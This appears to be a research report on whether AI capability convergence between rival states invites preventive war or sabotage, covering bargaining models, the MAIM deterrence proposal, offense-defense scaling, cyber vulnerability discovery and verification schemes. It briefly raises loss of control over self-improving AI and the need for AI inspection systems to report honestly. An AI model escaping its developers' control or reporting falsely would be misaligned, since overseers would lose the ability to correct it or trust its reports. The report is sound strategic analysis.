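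In Sytsma's terms, though, China's deployment may already be at its hardware limit. Huawei's largest systems come close to the performance of the best American ones by linking hundreds of chips, and China has enough electricity to make up for their lower efficiency. But its factories cannot make enough of those chips. The United States has the chips, and its cloud companies have customers who would find it expensive to move their AI systems elsewhere. A strategy based on deployment would help China most if it could make far more chips before American developers cut their prices.

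Rapid deployment also exposes a country to more accidents. A separate RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive one over time. Suppose two countries with economies of equal size use the same AI, and each would grow by 10% a year without accidents. If accidents reduce annual growth by one percentage point in one country and three in the other, the more resilient country's economy would be about 45% larger than its rival's after 20 years.

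## Would a shifting lead tempt either side to attack?

A country that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. If rival AI systems are becoming equal, the leader is losing its advantage, so convergence should give the leader more reason to attack and the laggard less. The United States did not start a war to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which suggests that this temptation need not lead to war. But an attacker risks less with sabotage than with war, and one well-known proposal would rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace until the systems become equal or the rivals reach an agreement.

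An attack is *preventive* if the attacker expects its relative position to worsen, and *preemptive* if the attacker expects the other side to strike very soon and gains by striking first.

### Why states that could bargain still fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Each then expects 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 30. Fearon asks why countries sometimes fail to agree on such a division, and finds two main reasons.

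One is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and determination that their rivals don't, and they can get a better deal by bluffing. Before the war of 1904–05, Russia badly underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this by announcing its strength, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan. A country whose AI had found a way into a rival's military networks would have the same problem, because the rival would fix the vulnerability as soon as it saw the proof.

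The other reason is that a rising power may promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger. This can cause a war even if both sides agree exactly on their relative strength. Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, no one could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

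*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. The rising side can make concessions to keep the peace, but in any year it can concede no more than everything in dispute that year. That is enough if power shifts slowly, because the two sides can strike a new bargain the next year, but it can't make up for what the declining side is about to lose in a large, sudden shift. Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

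The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one country develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). It concludes that both mechanisms, especially the lack of binding promises, create a significant risk of war. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme example of the large, fast shift that Powell describes.

### A condition for attacking

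Suppose two countries dispute something that yields one unit of benefit a year. One of them would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from next year onwards. Fighting would reduce its benefit by c, and it gives all future years together W times as much weight as this year.

If the country fights now, it expects p1 · (1 + W) − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole unit, and after that its share will match its new strength, which is worth W · p2. It therefore attacks if

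W(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + c

The left side is what the country will lose through its decline. The right side is the most that peace can add this year, plus the loss from war. The table uses W = 10, so the country values each year's benefits at about 91% of the previous year's, and c = 1, so the loss from war equals what the whole prize yields in a year.

| Country | p1 | p2 | W(p1 − p2) | (1 − p1) + c | Result |
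|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard expecting a large fall | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Attacks |
| Laggard expecting a small fall | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Waits |
| Leader expecting equality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Attacks |

A country that is behind in AI can still have an even chance in a war today, because its army and nuclear weapons do not depend on its AI. It attacks if it expects the other side's growing AI lead to end that parity, but not if it expects to stay nearly as strong.

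The leader in the table attacks even though the worst it faces is equality. A smaller expected decline is also enough to make a leader attack, because a rival has little to offer a country that already expects to win most of the prize. With these values, a country with a 0.5 chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than 0.15, while one with a 0.8 chance attacks if it expects a fall of more than 0.12.

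Expected convergence thus gives the laggard a reason to wait, since its chances will improve, and the leader a reason to attack before its advantage shrinks. Short of war, the leader might also rush an unsafe system into use. But the laggard can safely wait only if it expects the leader not to attack. On a steep S-curve, the gap between the two widens sharply before it closes. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning is 0.5 this year, 0.2 next year and 0.5 ever after. If the leader won't attack next year, the laggard can expect up to 5.7 units from waiting and only 4.5 from attacking. But next year the leader will have a 0.8 chance that is about to fall to 0.5, so by the condition above it will attack. A laggard that foresees this can expect at most 2.1 units from waiting, so it attacks this year. A large but brief lead can therefore be dangerous even if both sides know that they will end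 up equal.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition rests on the assumptions that each country is a single decision-maker that knows its exact chances of winning, that a war settles the dispute for good, and that the winner takes everything. Real governments contain people who disagree, and governments often misjudge their chances.

It also assumes that power shifts in one step. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.5 over fifteen years, it would drop by 0.02 a year. The left side would be only 0.2 in any year, and the rival could keep the peace by making concessions each year. The speed of AI progress therefore matters as much as the size of the lead.

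The treatment of costs matters even more. Here c is a one-off cost, so a country that cares enough about the future will fight over almost any decline. Powell instead lets war destroy a share d of the prize permanently. Very patient states then fight if

(p1 − p2) · (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 0.11 is enough to cause one. If it would destroy a third, the fall must be more than 0.5, and if it would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much, which is the best reason to think that a nuclear-armed leader would accept equality with a nuclear-armed rival. Even with one-off costs, the leader in the table no longer attacks once c reaches 2.8.

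### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. This is the closest historical match to a leading side that expects its rival to catch up, and some Americans did favour attacking before they lost their lead. The historian Gentile reports that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the years after 1945 and influenced military planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal, so the written record may understate how many were in favour. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also proposed preventive strikes, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

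The United States did not attack, partly because its atomic monopoly was less useful than it looked. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of western Europe. In the condition, p1 was therefore lower and c higher than one might expect when only one side had the bomb.

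Most American officials also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did, and a leader that thinks it has years left sees little reason to act at once. By the time they learned of the first Soviet test, the monopoly was over. An AI leader could also overestimate how much time it had if its rival kept its best systems secret.

Calls for preventive war continued even then, because the United States still had far more bombs and expected that advantage to shrink too. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly favoured a war to secure peace in August 1950, and the government disowned his speech. Earlier that year, Paul Nitze of the State Department had led the drafting of a new national strategy. *NSC-68*, a chapter on that strategy in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, records that Nitze thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had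 been the previous autumn. The strategy still rejected a preventive attack, partly on the grounds that bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

The formula has no separate term for repugnance. It could be included in the cost term, c, but if c can include any motive, the condition can be made to fit every case. The American nuclear monopoly shows that a leader can see its advantage disappearing and still not go to war. It is weaker evidence about what an AI leader would do, because one of the main obstacles in 1949 was that the weapon could not have won a war by itself. That obstacle would disappear if an AI system could disable a rival's forces in a single attack.

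### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country that fears falling behind can also try to slow its rival down through sabotage, which can be tempting even when a preventive war is not. For example, the laggard in the table that expects a small fall will lose 0.5 from the decline, far too little to justify a war. But if sabotage could prevent half of that loss, the laggard would gain from it as long as the expected harm to itself, including from the risk of starting a war, was less than 0.25.

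Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to turn this temptation into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear power does not attack because it expects to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, the saboteur instead acts before the rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, although in this report's terms it is mostly preventive.

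The clearest trigger for an attack is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Rivals would fear that the developer might gain weapons that could defeat nuclear deterrence. They would also fear that it might lose control of the system, which would worry even its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think no government would accept a rival's assurance that it would use ASI only for peaceful purposes. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength later.

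A state could act against a rival in ways that range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. It could start with the milder options and show that it was willing to escalate.

Deterrence might hold because frontier AI projects are hard to protect. They need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide or put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research. If every major power can disrupt the others' projects, none can count on completing a bid for dominance, so each has less reason to attempt one.

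To keep the threat from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments talk regularly about what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid protecting data centres in ways a rival would see as preparation for a breakout. They also propose keeping data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### Can the threat work?

Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that there is much to deter, because the United States and China are probably only months apart, a gap that may be too small to give either a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The evidence that AI research will accelerate that much is still weak, but a government could feel threatened without being certain of it.

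*Hidden progress* is a more serious problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states may be unable to see how far their rivals have got, so a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues add that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say that any race to build ASI creates them, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them.

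Countries would spy on and fear one another even without an explicit threat to sabotage advanced projects, but such a threat gives each of them another reason to hide its own. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI and share the risk of a disaster if they outrun safety research. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain in the model when each company's progress stays secret for a fixed period, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

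*Unclear red lines* make it hard for a developer to know what will provoke an attack. David Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier limits. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no one has taken down the American power grid.

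But a power cut is a single event that everyone would notice, while companies automate their research gradually. A rival that treated full automation as its red line would have to decide whether 60% or 90% was already too close, using figures that only the company could check.

*Dispersed or hardened data centres* would be harder to sabotage. A government could spread its chips over many sites, bury some sites or improve their defences. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be slow and expensive, which would delay the project. They add that a country that did it while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and that rivals could then justifiably consider stronger measures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.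 Physical attacks also leave the victim's scientists and methods intact. Partly for this reason, the threat may slow AI development without stopping it, as *Against racing to AGI* also expects.

*Retaliation* could turn sabotage into the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM could match MAD's reliable retaliation or its clear attribution of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs neither, because sabotage works by disabling the project, and the risk of it can deter a developer even if they never learn who was responsible. That may be true of covert attacks, but the same proposal also relies on early, limited attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim might take it for an accident or blame the wrong country. A victim that knows who attacked may feel obliged to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja hope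 that small steps and constant communication would keep such exchanges limited, but no nuclear powers have tried this over something both consider essential to their survival.

A developer might also ignore the threat. Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up an AI programme would be about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push it towards safer methods and force it to spend on protection. This reply is persuasive if rivals would attack only the most dangerous kinds of research, since a developer could avoid those and keep most of its programme, but it fails if rivals object to the lead itself.

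### An agreement backed by threats

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh say it relies, like MAIM, on the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat could take the place of the outside authority that the countries in Fearon's argument lack. Neither government could trust the other's promise to slow down, but each could ensure that the other would gain nothing by breaking it.

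Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that in the plan's scenario, unrestrained companies would have built superintelligence by 2030, but the agreement delays it until 2040. He listed the problems that the delay should help to solve, starting with losing control of AI, then the concentration of power, then a third world war. He thinks China and Russia might fear that the United States would use superintelligence to undermine their governments.

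The plan would also let other countries catch up. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that under the plan, AI research becomes transparent, many companies and countries get close to the frontier, and no state can safely cheat by suddenly using a large group of chips to pursue superintelligence. Letting others catch up resembles an old diplomatic practice that Fearon describes, in which a country that gained territory let others make compensating gains so they had less reason to attack it.

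It also requires the leader to accept equality, which is its reason for attacking in the table above. The long delay should make this easier. If a lead disappears over ten years, the leader loses little each year and the others can compensate it gradually, but if the lead disappears in a few months, there is no time for that.

Checking compliance would be the hardest part. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs governments to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment. The scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Governments would also have to trust the inspectors and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. If they cannot tell whether a rival is cheating, they may carry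 out the threatened sabotage against a country that has kept the agreement.

### Would belief in a ceiling make sabotage more attractive?

A laggard that believes in a capability ceiling has less reason to sabotage the leader if it can safely wait. It expects to reach the same level eventually, so an attack would risk war to prevent a temporary disadvantage. This argument is strongest if even the best possible AI could not disable a nuclear-armed country's forces, because the leader could then do little lasting harm while ahead.

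If AI at the ceiling would be that powerful, the same belief can make sabotage more attractive to the laggard. The laggard needs protection only until it catches up, so one successful delay might be enough. On the steep S-curve from earlier, sabotage that shortened a six-month lead to one month would cut the largest gap from 85% of the ceiling to 21%. Without a ceiling, the laggard would have to keep the lead short indefinitely.

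The leader might make a similar calculation. If everyone will eventually be equal, its lead is valuable only for what it can gain and keep in the meantime, and delaying the laggard would give it more time. It would have to weigh this against the danger to its own data centres, which the laggard might be able to damage even with less advanced AI.

Rivals may disagree about whether there is a ceiling. A leader that wants to avoid sabotage has a strong reason to announce that its progress has levelled off, whether or not this is true. A laggard would be unwise to believe it, and public test scores would not settle the question as long as companies can keep their best systems private.

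## Would a world of near-equal AI powers be stable?

Equal AI systems would not guarantee peace between the countries that own them. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether equal power prevents wars or causes them, and statistical studies have not resolved the question. Much depends on whether a country gains by striking first. Equal rivals have good reason to leave each other alone if each could survive an attack and hit back, but both have a reason to attack if the first strike would disarm the other side.

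### Does equal power prevent war or cause it?

Balance-of-power theorists expect equality to keep the peace. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that no world government exists to enforce laws, so nobody can stop a country much stronger than the rest from imposing its will. *Power Play*, a study of mediation in international crises, adds that equal rivals become more cautious because they cannot predict who would win.

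Power-transition theorists, who follow the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, think war is most likely when a challenger's power approaches or begins to exceed its opponent's. According to *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, parity provides the opportunity for war in this theory, and dissatisfaction with the existing order provides the willingness. On this view, a country that caught up with the leader in AI would be dangerous only if it also wanted to overturn arrangements the leader had made while ahead.

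*Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (Moul, 2003) found "very strong evidence" that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. Moul argued that earlier studies had obscured this by mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear "balances of terror", overlooking geography and alliances, and comparing only pairs of individual states.

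Using data for 1816 to 2001, Gibler (2017) reached a different conclusion in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. Neighbouring countries often become states at about the same time and in similar conditions, so they tend to be similar in strength, and their relative strength then changes little. If they also inherit something to fight about, such as an unsettled border, parity and conflict will occur together without one causing the other. The statistical link between parity and the outbreak of military disputes disappeared when Gibler accounted for any one of several measures of the conditions in which states were formed. Gibler also found no link between parity and wars.

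A country's size can distort the comparison too. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, used a model based on gravity, in which the risk of conflict rises with the size of two countries and falls with the distance between them. Unequal pairs seemed less prone to conflict, but power increased the risk, so conflict became more likely when one country grew stronger and the other did not, even if this made the pair less equal. If AI makes two rivals equal by making both much more powerful, Hegre's result is a reason to worry whichever theory of parity is right.

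Researchers still disagreed about whether a world of near-equal powers is stable when *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) came out. The paper criticizes earlier work for ignoring that a country's strength declines with distance. Armies do weaken as they move away from home, but a cyberattack can reach a distant country almost as easily as a nearby one.

The great powers Moul studied resemble the likely AI rivals more than Gibler's wider set of countries does, but most great-power wars predate nuclear weapons. Studies like these also usually measure power by indicators such as population, steel production, energy use and the size of the armed forces. None of them can show how countries behave when they are equal in AI.

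### When striking first pays

A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. In the earlier example, two equally strong countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war. If both wait, they share the territory and get 50 each. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning and expects 30.

Suppose first that defence is strong, so a country that attacks a waiting rival has only a 40% chance of winning. Each cell gives A's expected result, then B's.

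| Strong defence | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| A strikes | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |

A does better by waiting than by attacking, whatever B does. It gets 50 instead of 20 if B waits, and 40 instead of 30 if B attacks. The same is true of B, so neither attacks.

Now suppose that a surprise attack destroys most of the victim's forces and wins 90% of the time.

| Disarming first blow | B waits | B strikes |
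|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| A strikes | 70, −10 | 30, 30 |

A and B are equally strong in both tables, but now each does better by striking, whatever the other does. So both attack and expect 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by waiting.

Between these extremes, peace depends on each country trusting the other not to attack first. If a surprise attack wins 65% of the time, the attacker expects 45 and the victim 15. A country that is sure its rival will wait does better to wait too, but it does better to strike if it sees more than a 25% chance that the rival is about to attack. If a surprise attack wins 69% of the time, that threshold falls to 5%.

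A secure means of retaliation can restore stability even when the side that strikes first usually wins. If the victim's surviving weapons raised the attacker's losses from 20 to 100, an attacker with a 90% chance of winning would expect a payoff of −10 from attacking, compared with 50 from peace. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy.

Either table could describe two countries with identical AI. If the AI is better at finding and disabling weapons than at hiding and protecting them, equality at the capability ceiling could be more dangerous than equality below it.

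### What happens when both sides invest more?

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished the advantage of moving first from the relative value of spending on attack and spending on defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) sets aside the first and examines how the second changes when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. In two simple models, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

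In one model of a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and only the attacking troops in excess of twice the defender's strength at a point get through. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. If each has two, 1.2 units get through. But if each has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and nobody gets through.

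The other model concerns zero-days, which are security flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system contains N flaws, and the two sides' efforts are enough to find A and D of them, the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's finds are multiplied by the share of flaws that the defender has missed. The table uses 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is double |
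|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws would favor attackers until the defender could find about half of the flaws, and would then favor the defender. Once the defender has found every flaw, an attacker gains nothing by putting in twice the effort, so a follower could be safe without matching the leader's resources.

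The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, two rivals who can find exactly the same 80 flaws have no zero-days against each other, rather than 16. The model also leaves out new flaws and the time it takes to fix old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would gain the advantage only if they found most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

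Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage of any one point must stop an attack there. The defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. If it spends less, at least one point must be open enough for the attacker to exploit. And an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second of those conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of success. About two missiles get through in an attack of 10, and about 20 get through in an attack of 100. The ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a defender might fill the air around a target with them, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

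An advantage for attackers is not always bad for peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because missiles are hard to stop, so an attacker can't count on blocking the victim's surviving missiles. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how many arms to buy and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worse when attack does, because war is then likely, though it tends to be short and do little damage. They do worst in between, where they must buy many arms to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. If AI first strengthened attack and later defence, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, rivals might pass through this middle range twice.

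### Has AI helped cyber attackers or defenders so far?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding software flaws has become much easier but fixing them has not. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, in April and reported flaws to the maintainers of the affected software. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* records that they had patched only 75 flaws as of a 22 May update. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough.

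In the zero-day model, a defender who finds all 100 flaws but repairs only 50 still has 50 left, and an attacker who can also find them needs only one that works.

Attackers are also moving faster. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cyber security service for the European Union's institutions, cites a Google report on how long attackers take to exploit newly disclosed flaws. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven now, meaning that attacks typically begin a week before a patch is available. AI cannot explain the whole change, because the comparison starts long before models could find serious flaws.

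IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* concludes that defenders cannot keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. A writer in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that attackers must deceive, defenders must detect, and automation helps more with detection. The writer adds that no state has yet carried out a game-changing AI-powered attack that would previously have been impossible. This gives some reason to doubt the more alarming claims, though a state with such an ability might be saving it for a war.

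Several writers expect the attackers' advantage to be temporary. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* argues that AI can search software for flaws much more thoroughly than older methods, which only sampled it thinly. It expects this change to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 while patches spread slowly. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* also rejects a permanent imbalance, but notes that defenders can find, check and patch only some flaws automatically. A phone that updates overnight is much easier to protect than a power station whose operator can rarely shut it down for updates.

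For now, equal cyber skill seems closer to the case where a first strike can disarm the other side than to the case where defence is strong, at least for systems that are slow to patch. A zero-day also loses its value once the defender patches the flaw, so a country holding one during a crisis has a reason to use it soon.

### What could upset a balance?

Weapons and sensors might keep improving even if the AI systems that people use to design them do not. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials and experts, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have had its first deployment.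 Armed forces have no experience of what the paper calls "a century of military science occurring every decade".

At that speed, two countries nearly equal in AI could be years apart in a particular military technology if one started on it a few months earlier.

Three NATO members and Russia rely on missile submarines being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this could change. Superconductors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they have to be kept very cold. Materials that work at higher temperatures would make such detectors easier to deploy. AI is starting to show promise in the search for them, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. In the example above, being able to find the submarines would remove the threat of retaliation that made a surprise attack unattractive.

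The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast. A country would still have to build the sensors, spread them across whole oceans and destroy nearly all of its rival's submarines at about the same time. The same research might also make submarines harder to detect. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that few people have measured how much AI speeds up science. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories.

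*Hidden capability* would make any balance hard to verify. A country might make an important discovery inside a data centre, with no test flight or new factory for a rival to notice. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years before others published it. Pruet and colleagues think AI might also work out a rival's technical secrets independently. A government could then lose a secret advantage without any theft, and might not know it.

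A small difference in planning ability could also be decisive. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", in which a move looks good until its consequences appear several decisions later. If a trap closes at the seventh decision, a system that plans eight decisions ahead can avoid it, but one that plans six ahead cannot. The two systems might perform almost equally well in every other situation.

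Speed creates another danger. Experts interviewed for the OpenAI paper warned that AI could leave leaders less time to decide. Suppose two countries let AI systems answer each other's cyberattacks, and each response takes one minute. They could go through twenty rounds of retaliation before their leaders spoke by telephone. A government could require a person to approve each step, but it would be tempted to drop that rule if it thought the rival's systems would win while it waited for approval. A government whose forces can survive an attack has less need to hurry.

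### More powers make more pairs

If followers can reach the ceiling, there may be more than two near-equal powers. The number of pairs among n powers is n(n−1)/2, which grows much faster than the number of powers. The table shows the chance of at least one war in a year if each pair independently has a 1% chance of war that year.

| Powers | Pairs | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
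| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |

Some pairs of powers are less likely to fight than others, and wars between pairs are not independent. France and Britain are very unlikely to fight each other, while a war between two other countries could draw in their allies. More powers can also make an attack less attractive, because if one of five equal powers attacks, the other four can unite against it. This is the classic argument of balance-of-power theory, but it depends on the four acting together before the attacker wins.

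Deterrence by the threat of retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked, so it becomes less reliable as more actors acquire the same abilities. If only two countries can carry out a certain cyberattack and one of them is hit, it knows whom to blame. If ten can, the victim has nine suspects, and the real attacker might hope to start a war between two of the others.

Some of the new actors might not be countries. Pruet and colleagues point out that if important levels of AI are very expensive to reach, perhaps only the United States and China will get there, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant. If they are very cheap to reach, small groups might develop destabilising weapons. Such a group may have no territory or cities for anyone to threaten.

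### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no actor can justifiably be confident of winning. A country whose AI systems lead on tests may not know how they would perform against an enemy trying to make them fail. It also cannot be sure what its rival has developed in secret, or whether the rival is already inside its networks. In 2023, the United States discovered that a Chinese operation known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Military technologies have also often surprised the people who used them, from tanks in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts.

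In the example with the two tables, suppose a country thinks a surprise attack has either a 40% or a 90% chance of success, and considers the two equally likely. Its average chance is 65%, so it expects 45 from attacking and 50 from peace. It would wait, provided it was fairly sure its rival would wait too.

But uncertainty can just as easily lead to war if governments are optimistic about what they don't know. As Fearon argued, countries that disagree about their relative strength may find no bargain that both prefer to fighting. Drexler himself warns that rivals may interpret the same facts very differently, so that one side's precaution looks to the other like preparation for an attack.

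He also thinks an end to the uncertainty could be dangerous. A country that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures while it still could. One possibility he mentions is a nuclear explosion high above the sea near the rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres, including those in data centres, without directly killing people. The attacker might gamble that the rival would respond in the same way instead of bombing cities.

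### Could AI remove some causes of war?

If wars happen partly because governments misjudge their chances, better forecasts could prevent some of them. Suppose the same territory is worth 100, war again costs each side 20, and striking first gives no advantage. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war and will accept no less in a settlement. No division can give them the 120 they demand in total. If good forecasts convinced each side that its real chance was 50%, each would again settle for anything above 30. With these costs, a peaceful division is impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 140%, so a forecast that removed only some of the overconfidence might be enough to make a settlement possible.

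Pruet and colleagues report that AI systems can already forecast some world events about as accurately as experts, and they list better diplomacy among AI's possible benefits. An AI negotiator could search thousands of combinations of trade terms, borders and arms limits for one that both governments prefer to fighting. Drexler thinks rivals who recognise that they are all exposed to danger will find more arrangements that benefit everyone.

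Better information prevents wars that come from mistakes, but not wars that come from a real advantage in striking first. If a surprise attack really would succeed 90% of the time, accurate forecasts would give both countries a reason to strike. Pruet and colleagues similarly say that a clearer view of the competition could encourage a country to take risks because it was confident of victory. Forecasts also don't solve Fearon's other problem, that a rising power cannot bind itself to remain moderate.

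Monitoring could help with that problem. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which inspections let each side confirm limits on the other's weapons without learning how they work. If one side started to break an agreement, the other would have time to respond. Rivals could begin by working together on inspection methods and safety standards, without either giving up its present strategy. In his most hopeful scenario, they would later use AI to build large numbers of weapons that each side can verify are useful only for defence.

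This requires inspectors to detect the capabilities that matter, including discoveries that exist only as files in a data centre. Both governments must trust the inspection software, even though each will suspect the other of tampering with it. They must also believe a forecast that contradicts their own generals, and limit weapons that might have given them an advantage. Finally, their AI systems must honestly report what they find.

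Stability also depends on the order in which new abilities arrive. Drexler expects provably secure software first, then reliable systems for inspection, then a large increase in manufacturing, and finally the mass deployment of defensive weapons, which depends on all the others. Faster AI progress might shorten the wait, but he doesn't think it would change the order. Rivals would therefore have to survive a period of competition in offensive weapons before they had the defences that could make their equality safe.

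## Is racing worth it if leads do not last?

Racing makes sense only if being first is worth the added risk of a catastrophe. A lead of a year or two is worth much less than a permanent one, so convergence weakens the case for racing. But convergence can also make a race more dangerous, because the closer two rivals are, the more easily one can overtake the other by giving up a little safety.

### The value of racing

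A developer can estimate the value of racing as

(added chance of being first × worth of being first) − (added chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe)

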